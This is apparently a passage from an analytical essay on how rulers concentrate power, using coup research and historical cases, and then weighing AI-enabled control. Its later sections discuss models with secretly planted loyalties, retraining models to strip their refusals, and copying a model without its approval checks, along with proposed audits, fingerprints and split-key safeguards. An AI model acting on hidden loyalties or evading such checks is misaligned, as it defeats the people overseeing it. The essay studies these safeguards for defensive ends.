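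Researchers can also judge how common one-man rule is by classifying whole regimes. By one widely used classification, personalist regimes made up 23 percent of dictatorships in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010. The share can rise because groups lose power to their leaders or because other kinds of dictatorship disappear. Suppose there were 100 dictatorships, 23 of them personalist, and 42 of the others became democracies. The personalist share would reach 40 percent without any group losing power to its leader. Something like this happened between 1989 and 1991, when communist parties lost power across eastern Europe.

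In their introduction to a special issue of *Democratization*, Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that such fixed labels also hide gradual change. One executive can accumulate power for years while the regime keeps the same label.

### What helps a leader get ahead of his allies

Geddes, Wright and Frantz attribute much of the difference to how united the group was before it took power. *Power Concentration* (2018), a chapter of their book, argues that when the elite is divided, a leader can bargain with each faction separately, and a faction that holds out for a larger share risks losing its place to one that will settle for less.

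Discipline inside the army also matters. A general who wants the dictator to consult him has to threaten a coup if he is ignored and promise support if he isn't. He can do neither if his junior officers might disobey him. Geddes and colleagues give Turkey as an example of a united army. Its high command planned the 1980 coup, the generals voted on it, and they ruled through a council of service chiefs before organising a return to civilian government.

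Zambia's ruling party was much less able to restrain its leader, Kenneth Kaunda. Until 1967 he chose the members of its executive committee himself, and members who owe their seats to a leader are unlikely to stop him. The party then held its first internal elections, the new committee split along ethnic and regional lines, and Kaunda took back control of it.

In their review of earlier research, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that personalism also rises with oil income, which lets a ruler pay supporters without sharing power. Foreign backing can help a ruler concentrate power by making a coup less likely to succeed and purges safer.

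The sharpest increases come after failed coups. A dictator's score rises by about 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 in a year when he survives one. Across 139 failed coups, the average score fell slightly in the three years beforehand, then climbed from about 0.37 to 0.50 within two years. Most of the increase comes from the security forces.

After a failed coup, the leader knows which officers opposed him, and for a while the survivors can't credibly threaten another. Failed assassinations and new civil wars don't produce the same jump toward one-person rule. This suggests that exposing and defeating insiders matters more than danger in general.

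Gaddafi's rise fits the pattern. He first ruled as chairman of a council of twelve officers, and in the early 1970s he handed the premiership to a colleague. In 1975 some council members and army officers tried to overthrow him and failed. He then cut the council to five members, abolished it two years later, and filled sensitive army posts with members of his tribe and, later, of his family.

About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. Allies who try to stop a leader by force therefore have about an even chance of removing him, and a failed attempt will probably make him stronger.

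### The Soviet Union after Stalin and Khrushchev

Stalin's lieutenants divided his offices among themselves when he died in March 1953. The others were most afraid of Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the security police. In June they had army officers arrest him during a meeting in the Kremlin, and he was dead by the end of the year.

Nikita Khrushchev gradually became the leading figure. In June 1957 most members of the Presidium, the party's top committee, tried to dismiss him. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do that. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, sent military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, and they sided with Khrushchev. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov.

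In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues tried again to remove him. This time they had the support of the head of the KGB, the security service, and of enough of the Central Committee, and Khrushchev retired without resisting. The Central Committee then decided that one person should no longer be both party leader and premier. Leonid Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin became premier.

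Brezhnev became the dominant figure but left most of his colleagues in their posts. He lasted 18 years, the longest of the 93 dictators in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data who never took any of the eight steps. The others, excluding one, averaged less than three years in office, so his career is a poor guide to how long a leader can usually share power.

The rule that allowed the party to remove Khrushchev, which formally placed the Central Committee above the party's leader, already existed under Stalin. But Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members chosen in 1934. By 1957 the rule was a real check on the leader, because the security police no longer killed Central Committee members for opposing him and the army was willing to fly them to a vote.

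### Coup-makers in Argentina, Chile and Zimbabwe

Argentina's armed forces took power in March 1976 with a plan to stop any one officer from dominating. The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta that could appoint and dismiss the president. The services divided government posts roughly equally, and officers from all three reviewed new laws.

No president came close to making himself irremovable during the seven years of junta rule in Argentina. General Jorge Videla served as president until his term ended in 1981. The junta dismissed his successor, Roberto Viola, within nine months. Leopoldo Galtieri then weakened the separation between the presidency and command of the army by holding both jobs, but his generals forced him out days after Argentina lost the Falklands War in June 1982.

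Chile's junta of 1973 also began as a group of equals, made up of the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police. Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, at first spoke of rotating the leadership. In 1974 he became head of state, with no fixed date for handing over power, and kept command of the army. In practice, a new secret police force reported to him.

The air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, objected to Pinochet's growing power and called for a timetable to return to civilian rule. In July 1978 Pinochet dismissed him with the support of the other two commanders. Most of the air force's generals left with Leigh, and a much less senior officer replaced him.

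Pinochet's rule still fell short of one-person rule under the test of veto and removal, even though it is one of the best-known examples of a general taking over a junta. New laws needed the junta's unanimous approval. After voters rejected another term for him in the October 1988 plebiscite, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, publicly admitted the defeat. By Matthei's account, he and the other commanders then refused to give Pinochet emergency powers.

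The army was the largest service in both Chile and Argentina, so its size can't explain why Pinochet lasted and Argentina's presidents did not. Argentina's junta could replace the president and set his term, while Chile's junta had no regular occasion to consider whether Pinochet should continue.

Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, is a current example of a leader postponing that occasion. He took office in 2017 after a military coup ended Robert Mugabe's 37 years in power. *The Legal Path to Autocracy*, an opinion piece (Pousadela, 2026), describes a constitutional amendment that Mnangagwa signed in July 2026. The amendment lengthened presidential and parliamentary terms from five years to seven and moved the next election from 2028 to 2030. After that, a parliament his party dominates could renew his mandate without a popular vote.

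Pousadela notes that a coup can get a country suspended from the African Union, while presidents who rewrite the rules have faced no such penalty. Leaders who extend their own terms have tended to last longer than leaders who arrive by coup, although a president who can change the constitution is probably secure already. Because of the amendment, any ally who hoped to succeed Mnangagwa in 2028 has to wait or act against him. We can't tell from the amendment whether the generals who installed him could still remove him.

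### Venice's long-lived oligarchy

Venice shows that shared rule can survive for centuries. Its head of state, the doge, held office for life, and some early doges tried to found dynasties by making their sons co-rulers. From 1268 until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797, leading citizens chose each doge through a sequence of lotteries and votes, which made it hard for any family to know in advance whom to bribe. In the last stage, 41 electors voted, and the winner needed at least 25 votes.

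Once elected, the doge swore an oath that listed what he could not do, and officials revised the list before each election. He could not open official letters without his councillors present. The Council of Ten, which handled state security, could act against him. Its own members served for a year and could not immediately serve again. In 1355 the Ten had Doge Marino Faliero beheaded for plotting to make himself a prince. A century later they forced Francesco Foscari to step down.

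These rules worked because the doge had no army of his own and the men who could enforce them belonged to many rival families. But Venice is famous partly because it was unusual, and anyone who studied only Venice would badly overestimate how long oligarchies last. Many of the self-governing cities of northern Italy, including Milan, Verona and Ferrara, fell under single lords in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries.

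### China from collective leadership to Xi

After Mao died in 1976, China's leaders tried to prevent another ruler like him. They divided responsibilities within the party's top committee, and the 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms. But no written rule set the same limit for the two more important posts, party leader and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Retirement from those posts depended on custom and on elders powerful enough to insist on it.

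Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012. The legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022. His control of the military commission has since become much more personal. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that the removal of Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli on 28 August left Xi and one other person as the only active members of a body that once had seven.

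The party's Politburo expelled both men on 21 September after approving the commission's own reports on their cases, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the charges included forming cliques and factions as well as corruption. Officers who want to restrain a leader first have to talk to one another, so the charge of forming cliques and factions would cover the early stages of any attempt.

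In October, the Central Committee promoted the remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) says that Xi is widely expected to win a fourth five-year term in about a year. At the same meeting, the committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). The army is also extending the "chairman responsibility system", which gives the commission's chairman the final say.

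Xi has shown that he can remove his generals, but outsiders know much less about whether the generals and the Politburo could still remove him. He might have purged the commission because nobody could resist, or because he feared resistance. In Svolik's terms, the public record fits both an established dictator and a contested one.

### Limits of the evidence

Personal power and time in office are linked, but it is hard to tell which causes which. Leaders who took none of the eight steps usually fell quickly. That might be because a dictator has to grab power to survive, or equally because these leaders' colleagues removed them before they had time to grab any.

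Coding also requires a lot of judgement. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda date Mao's personal control of the military to 1964, when he changed China's defence strategy. But he had dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 for criticising him, and a historian could reasonably choose that date instead. Promoting loyal officers is also ambiguous, since a whole junta may want them.

No score marks the point at which allies lose their veto. Mussolini would probably have scored high on most of the eight questions in 1942, a year before his Grand Council voted against him. The scores are a better measure of how much a leader has done to weaken his allies than of whether he has succeeded.

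The scores end in 2010, and all the figures cover only dictatorships, so we can learn little from them about an alliance between an elected head of government and an AI company.

### What would carry over to AI-enabled control

Most dictators tried to gain personal power, often within their first year, and that motive does not depend on having human soldiers. A leader who relied on AI would still benefit from divided allies and from choosing the people who are supposed to check him. A head of state who appointed every member of the board overseeing the government's AI would be in much the same position as Kaunda.

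AI could strengthen the effect of failed coups. Gaddafi took years to fill the army with relatives and build new units to counterbalance it. A ruler who discovered a plot among officials with access to AI could cancel their access and give their work to other copies of the system the same day.

Svolik's figures on how leaders were removed are the least likely to hold under AI-enabled control. Serving members of the security forces have taken part in more than 96 percent of coup attempts since 1946, and machines controlled by the leader could replace them. The Argentine arrangement would survive only if the army, navy and air force each controlled machines that the president could not command.

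Formal rules could matter more or less under AI-enabled control than they do now. Khrushchev's appeal to the Central Committee worked in 1957 because Zhukov was willing to fly its members to Moscow. Khrushchev would probably have lost if the aircraft and security forces had obeyed only the Presidium's majority, and he would not have needed Zhukov if they had automatically obeyed whoever won a Central Committee vote.

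Even the most personal rulers in the record relied on other people. In 1980 Gaddafi needed East German military advisers to help him put down a mutiny by an air force unit. Lianhe Zaobao reports that after the October 2026 meeting the Chinese army organised 37 lectures and 41 discussion sessions on the meeting's decisions, which reached more than 101,000 people directly. A ruler would not need to persuade machines in this way.

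## Whether insiders would defect

People a ruler has to persuade can also defect, which means refusing his orders, exposing his plans or joining his opponents. Whether each of them is willing to defect depends partly on what he thinks the others will do. A soldier who refuses to fire while the rest of his unit obeys will probably face a court martial, but if the whole unit refuses, there may be nobody left to arrest him.

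### What officers expect of one another

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), built this idea into a theory of coups. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what everyone else is doing. Some earlier writers had treated it as a battle that the stronger side wins, and others as a kind of election that the more popular side wins. Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to end up with the winners and keep their soldiers safe.

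Beliefs about who will win can matter more than politics. Suppose an officer mildly prefers the plotters. Being on the winning side is worth 100 to him if the plotters win and 80 if the ruler wins, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the plotters win, he joins them when 100p is more than 80(1 − p), which is when p is above about 44 percent. A colleague who mildly prefers the ruler has the two values reversed, so he joins when p is above about 56 percent. Both men join if they put the plotters' chances at 70 percent and both stay loyal if they put them at 30 percent, so the difference in their politics affects what they do only when they think the chances are between about 44 and 56 percent.

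A ruler whom most officers dislike can stay in power for years because each officer enforces the ruler's orders, expecting the others to do the same. Expectations about what others will do can also make the stronger side lose. The hardliners who tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991 had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters had little backing. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament building.

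The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's general theory but thinks he is wrong to dismiss ideology. Singh's data begin in 1950, and seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana, while Orbach studies earlier coups. In Germany in July 1944, both the conspirators and their enemies assumed that soldiers would not follow a rebellion while Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion, and hardly anyone would defy an emperor they considered divine. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points to a coup in Singh's own study that collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

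In the same example, an officer might be so devoted to the ruler that winning alongside the plotters is worth only 5 to him. He would then join only if their chance of success were above 95 percent. If his colleagues know that most officers feel this way, they will expect the plot to fail, so loyalty affects both what officers want and what they expect others to do.

American soldiers may be in this position with respect to the law. Davidson says on AXRP that they strongly oppose breaking it and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, so a president would struggle to get their help with a coup. Machines built to obey one person would not have to guess what other machines would do. They would not desert him because he seemed to be losing or because of a rumour that everyone else had changed sides. Only the people able to change the machines' instructions would still have to guess what the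 others would do, as in Singh's game, and there might be very few of them.

### Guards strong enough to take over

Any force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They have usually concluded that a dangerous enemy makes a coup more likely, because the ruler has to build a stronger army to fight it.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this reasoning overlooks the enemies a general would inherit by overthrowing the ruler. If those enemies are likely to defeat him, he would be risking his life for a position he would soon lose.

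In their model, when two equally competent sides fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. Suppose a general's army has strength 3 and the ruler's guards have strength 1, so a coup succeeds 75 percent of the time. The general values ruling at 100, his present position at 50 and defeat at 0, and attempting a coup subtracts 10 from the value he gets. Whether he stays loyal or takes over, he then has to beat the outside enemy to keep what he has.

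| Strength of the outside enemy | Chance that the army beats it | Worth of staying loyal | Worth of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 65 |
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 27.5 |
| 9 | 25% | 12.5 | 8.75 |

With these numbers, the general stays loyal once the enemy's strength is above 4.5. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes less from the enemy than from uncertainty about it, especially when the general knows more than the ruler. A ruler who overestimates the enemy gives his general a large army, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, can safely use that army against the ruler.

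Armies can also bring a ruler down by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that a competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. It will reliably fight for him only against radical movements that threaten the whole elite.

AI could help a ruler with this dilemma even while his guards were human. If it let him judge foreign threats well without relying on his generals, they would lose much of their advantage in knowledge. But a ruler who defeated all his foreign enemies would be in the first row of the table, where a coup is most attractive. So someone who conquered the world with human commanders would have good reason to fear them afterwards, and machines that obeyed only him would remove that fear.

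### How many people can keep a secret

Insiders can also stop a power grab by exposing it before it happens. If each of n people has the same chance p of exposing a plan, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5 percent, a plan known to 100 people will almost certainly be exposed, while a plan known to three probably won't be. One simple reason to worry about AI doing the work of a conspirator's staff is that fewer people would need to know the plan.

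The 5 percent applies to the plan's whole duration. If it were 5 percent a year, three people would have only a 46 percent chance of keeping the secret for five years.

Real insiders don't decide independently, though, because they have the same leader, hear the same justifications and fear the same punishments. Suppose that in nine groups out of ten nobody would ever talk, and that in the tenth each member has a 50 percent chance of talking. The average is still 5 percent per person, but nine of the ten groups would never leak, however many members they had.

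| People who know | Chance of secrecy if they decide independently | Chance of secrecy if loyalties vary by group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 91% |

In the last column, adding people hardly matters, because nearly all the risk depends on whether the group as a whole is loyal. Actual groups probably fall between the two columns. The volunteer's dilemma may also make each person less likely to speak as the group grows. The figures based on independence therefore probably exaggerate how much protection large groups give.

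Exposing a plan doesn't necessarily stop it. Someone with the power to act has to believe the warning and be willing to oppose the leader.

### OpenAI's founders, board and staff

Insiders dealt with these problems in the dispute over who should control OpenAI, although nobody in it was trying to seize a state. In September 2017 its founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company. Elon Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be its chief executive. OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails while Musk was suing it, and the company chose which ones to release.

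Two of the founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that his initial control would soon give way to a larger board, on which he expected to have about 25 percent of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman feared he would keep control whatever he intended at the time. Myerson's captains face the same commitment problem. The two also questioned Altman's motives and asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him.

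Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners, and had come close to accepting the deal. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He resigned as co-chair the following February.

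Six years later, the staff's ability to leave gave them a great deal of leverage. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, and said it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Brockman resigned the same day. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned on 22 November. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted against him, lost their board seats, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts.

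The letter had some features of Singh's coordination game. The first people to sign took a risk, but once most of the company had signed, holding out was probably more uncomfortable than joining. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors and Microsoft also pressed for Altman's return. We can't tell how many people signed out of loyalty, for the money or to stop the company from collapsing.

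In this case the staff's defection protected Altman from the board, the only body entitled to remove him. The staff could defeat the board's decision to dismiss him, so they had a veto under the test of veto and removal. Altman also needed them, because he would probably have stayed out if most of them had backed the board.

If AI had been able to do the staff's work, their threat to leave would have done OpenAI little harm, and Microsoft would have gained little by hiring them. The board could have ignored the letter if it controlled the AI, whereas Altman, if he had control, could have ignored the board without a single signature. Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, would have kept its influence either way. Sutskever and Brockman had foreseen this loss of leverage in 2017. But Google DeepMind's figures on coding show that a leading laboratory still needed people to direct most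 of its work in 2026, so a mass walkout would still have hurt it badly.

Control came up again when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit company on the condition that he control it, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk's side accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a charitable trust by restructuring OpenAI and ending the nonprofit board's sole control over the business. In May, the jury found in an advisory verdict that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The verdict therefore did not settle who was right about control.

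In court, each side had reason to describe the other as power-hungry. The 2017 emails are better evidence that the founders really feared one-person control, because they wrote them years before the lawsuit. They feared it enough to turn down Musk's terms and the money that came with them. But the board they kept instead could not enforce its decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

### AI systems that refuse

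If machines replace soldiers and officials, developers could build the machines to refuse some orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI systems to refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings such as government. It contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only to keep the person they serve out of trouble.

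A human official who commits a crime for his boss may go to prison, but this threat would not deter an AI henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. In a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he might have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI from certain government jobs unless its makers can show that it rigorously follows the law.

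Anthropic tries to build a broader kind of refusal into its Claude models. In the constitution it published for them in 2026, it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people involved are accountable and whether they are acting openly. If Claude becomes persuaded that giving one party outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

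These two approaches would lead to different results when a ruler can change the law. Mnangagwa lengthened his own term through a constitutional amendment, and a system that only followed Zimbabwean law would have had little ground to object. Anthropic says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them, but Claude then has to judge what is legitimate, which people often dispute. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes another problem with the legal approach, which is that existing laws may not forbid acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale.

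Copies of one model also vary less than human soldiers do. If a general gives a thousand soldiers a questionable order, some will probably object. A thousand copies of the same model, given the same information, would tend to reach the same answer, so they would resemble the groups in the last column of the secrecy table. If the model reliably refuses such orders, this uniformity makes it better than a human army, because every copy refuses. But a justification that gets one copy to comply may work on all of them. A government that used systems from several independent developers would be less vulnerable to a single failure.

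Refusal also has limited effect. Anthropic generally wants Claude to raise concerns or decline a task instead of taking drastic action by itself. Claude could block work the ruler couldn't get done any other way, but its refusal would not remove him, and other people might not learn what he had asked for.

The most serious objection is that a leader could order the model retrained so that it no longer refuses. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to retrain it or shut it down, because training may have given it bad values that nobody has noticed. Claude could therefore refuse to help with a coup and later accept training that made it willing to help. Anthropic makes an exception when somebody has stolen the model or when insiders bypass the company's official decision-making process. Claude then no longer has to support their attempts to correct it. This exception offers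 some protection against a rogue executive, but much less against a leader who controls the official process.

Claude's constitution does little to bind Anthropic. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic can amend it, and thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls it a tool for training AI, not a binding commitment or a source of legal liability. A commentary in Lawfare objects to the name because a political constitution limits the power of rulers and Anthropic's isn't meant to. The constitution also doesn't fully apply to some specialised models, so a government that bought one could not assume that it would refuse the same orders as the models that are fully covered.

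Anthropic could in principle train Claude to resist any change to its values. No leader could then easily remove the refusals, but nobody could correct Claude if it turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic accepts the risk of misuse by its own leadership partly because it considers an AI that nobody can correct to be a worse risk while people can't reliably check an AI's values. Requiring several people to approve changes to the refusals might reduce both risks, as long as the leader could not appoint all of them.

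### Protecting people who report wrongdoing

Today, removing a model's refusals takes engineers, who could report it but might lose a great deal by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks from AI.

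California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this complaint. It bars developers of the most advanced AI from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

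The law defines a catastrophic risk largely in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage. An engineer who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might not be sure whether this counted, at least before anyone had used it. California separately protects employees who report illegal conduct, but there may be no specific law against a hidden loyalty in a commercial model. Legislators could close this gap by explicitly including secret loyalties and the unauthorised removal of safeguards among the things employees may report.

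Better wording would not help much if the person receiving the report was involved in the wrongdoing. An employee who suspects a chief executive can go to the government, but one who suspects the head of government may have to rely on a legislature, a court or the press. Courts usually compensate whistleblowers months or years after they lose their jobs, and a successful coup could end the courts' independence before then. Wider protection also has drawbacks, because some employees will make mistaken accusations and others may disclose secrets that help foreign rivals.

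Legal protection also becomes less effective as the number of human insiders falls. Suppose it raises each person's chance of exposing a plan from 5 to 15 percent, and people decide independently. The chance that ten people keep the secret drops from 60 to 20 percent, but for three people it drops only from 86 to 61 percent. If a leader could use AI systems to retrain other AI systems without human help, there would be no human witnesses for the law to protect.

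## Whether AI could make power-sharing binding

AI might help a leader do without human helpers, but it might also help his allies hold him to an agreement. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people with conflicting values could jointly design AI systems whose goals represent a compromise, and then arm those systems to enforce it. In Myerson's model, a leader's promises are credible only if his captains can depose him. Jointly built AI systems could hold him to his promises instead, and they would remain in place after he no longer needed captains.

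The three authors offer this idea as speculation. They think disagreement between powerful parties is a bigger obstacle to lasting institutions than cost, and that AI might make agreement easier. A ruling group would need terms that all its members accept, an AI system that follows those terms, proof for every member that the system does so, and a way to stop any one member from retraining or replacing it. The system would also have to be strong enough to defeat a member who broke the agreement.

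### Writing the terms

Suppose three rulers agree to divide all new computing power equally, and one then designs a chip ten times as efficient. He thinks he owes the others two-thirds of the chips he would have built under the old design, but they think he owes them two-thirds of the new ones. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle a case like this.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares two ways of recording a deal between AI agents in a trading game. In one, a program enforces the deal automatically. In the other, the record is the whole negotiation in plain language, and a judge later decides what the deal requires. A program would leave the three rulers nothing to argue about, but it might divide the chips in a way none of them intended. A judge could consider what the rulers were trying to achieve, but they would have to trust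 the judge.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe something like an AI judge for a power-sharing agreement. Before the members signed, it could question them about a wide range of difficult cases and store enough information about the members to predict what they would have said about later cases. Error correction and copies in many places would protect this record from accidental damage. If the AI systems in use changed as they learned, the members could start up a copy saved on the day they signed and ask it to decide the case.

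That copy would know nothing about events since then, and whoever briefed it could mislead it. The proposed remedy is to brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the case, but this helps only if some of the briefings are accurate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many agreements depend on information from the real world. A ban on private armies would do little if the AI judge learned about armies only from the member who was building one.

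### Proof for every member

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two players could keep a bargain if their programs could read each other's code. Suppose both players do better if they cooperate than if they cheat each other, but each would do best by cheating a partner who cooperates. Each submits a program to play on their behalf. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and a player who submits a different one loses the other's cooperation.

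*Conditional Recall* (2025) describes two problems with this approach. A player may be unable to inspect all of the other player's code, or the other player may change it after the inspection. Both problems apply to modern AI. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can work out what it will do in a crisis by reading them.

Forethought suggests a way to detect later changes. Developers would compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. They would store the fingerprint in several safe places and check regularly that it still matched. But a model that was secretly loyal to one member from the start would pass every check. The members would also need to know that their computers were running the fingerprinted model.

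Forethought recommends audits to find loyalties that someone planted in a model during training. Auditors would examine the model's internal workings, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. A planted loyalty may be much easier to spot in these records than in the model's behaviour. Each member of a ruling group could send his own auditors, but this would work badly if one member's engineers were far ahead of everyone else's.

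AI companies have started to let outsiders inspect their models on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. These organisations were there at OpenAI's invitation, but rulers who distrusted one another would need inspectors whom no single ruler could dismiss.

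### How much force the AI would need

An AI system that could detect a broken promise but not punish it would be no more useful than a human judge without police. In the group whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, each member could give the same share of his forces to a system they have built together.

| Share handed over | AI system | Strongest member | Strongest two together | All three together |
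|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.75 | 6.75 | 9.0 |
| 35% | 4.2 | 3.25 | 5.85 | 7.8 |
| 45% | 5.4 | 2.75 | 4.95 | 6.6 |
| 55% | 6.6 | 2.25 | 4.05 | 5.4 |

If they hand over 25 percent, the strongest member can defy the system alone. At 35 percent, he needs a partner. At 45 percent, it takes all three members to defeat the system, so together they could still correct it if it turned out to have the wrong goals. At 55 percent, they could not defeat it even together.

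The members would probably like to stay near 45 percent, but that would be hard. If the strongest doubled the forces he had kept, he would have 5.5 and could beat the system on his own. The agreement would have to limit what members could build, or let the AI system grow along with their forces. If the system grew too much, they could no longer correct it.

### Giving several people the keys

The members might prefer to keep making the decisions themselves and use AI only to enforce their voting rules. Under split control, an AI system acts on certain orders only if several people approve. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that can divide a secret key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the curve. Any three people can reconstruct the key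 because three points determine a parabola. Two people who pool their points learn nothing about the key.

Split control could cover retraining as well as military orders. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards, and having different teams control different stages of development. It warns that retraining is hard to police, because technical staff often adjust models during ordinary research and any adjustment could undo the original rules.

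Suppose five people hold approval rights, three must agree, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent. Adding the chances of four or five brings the total to about 0.9 percent. If one person held the only key, the chance of misuse would be 10 percent.

The number of approvals required also determines how easily the group gets stuck. The results below assume that each person also has a 10 percent chance of refusing a necessary order.

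| Approvals needed | Chance that enough people are corrupt | Chance that refusals block a necessary order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Five people who can each act alone are more dangerous than one, because a plotter needs only one of them to be corrupt. Requiring all five to agree nearly eliminates misuse but lets any one of them block every decision. From 1652 a single deputy could break up a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and cancel the laws passed in it, and foreign powers later bribed deputies to do so.

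The 0.9 percent figure assumes that whether one of the five people is corrupt is independent of whether the others are. Suppose instead that somebody has a 5 percent chance of being able to bribe or threaten all five at once, and that otherwise each has about a 5.3 percent chance of being corrupt. Each person is still corrupt 10 percent of the time, but the chance that at least three are corrupt rises to 5.1 percent. A ruler who commands the police may be able to arrest all five in one night, and he needs only three of them to give in.

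The holders may also collude without outside pressure. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, three of five equal members can expel the other two and then remain stable, and a three-vote rule would let three holders do this. The group could require three approvals for ordinary orders but all five to change who holds the keys. That would protect each member's place, but one stubborn member could then stop the group from replacing a colleague who had defected to an enemy.

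None of this helps if one member controls the data centre. If his troops guard it, he might copy the model, remove the part that checks for approvals and run it elsewhere, or cut the power. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries. Britain and the United States agreed not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, before the bombing of Japan, but gave up its veto in January 1948. At that point only the United States had atomic bombs, and Britain was relying on American economic aid.

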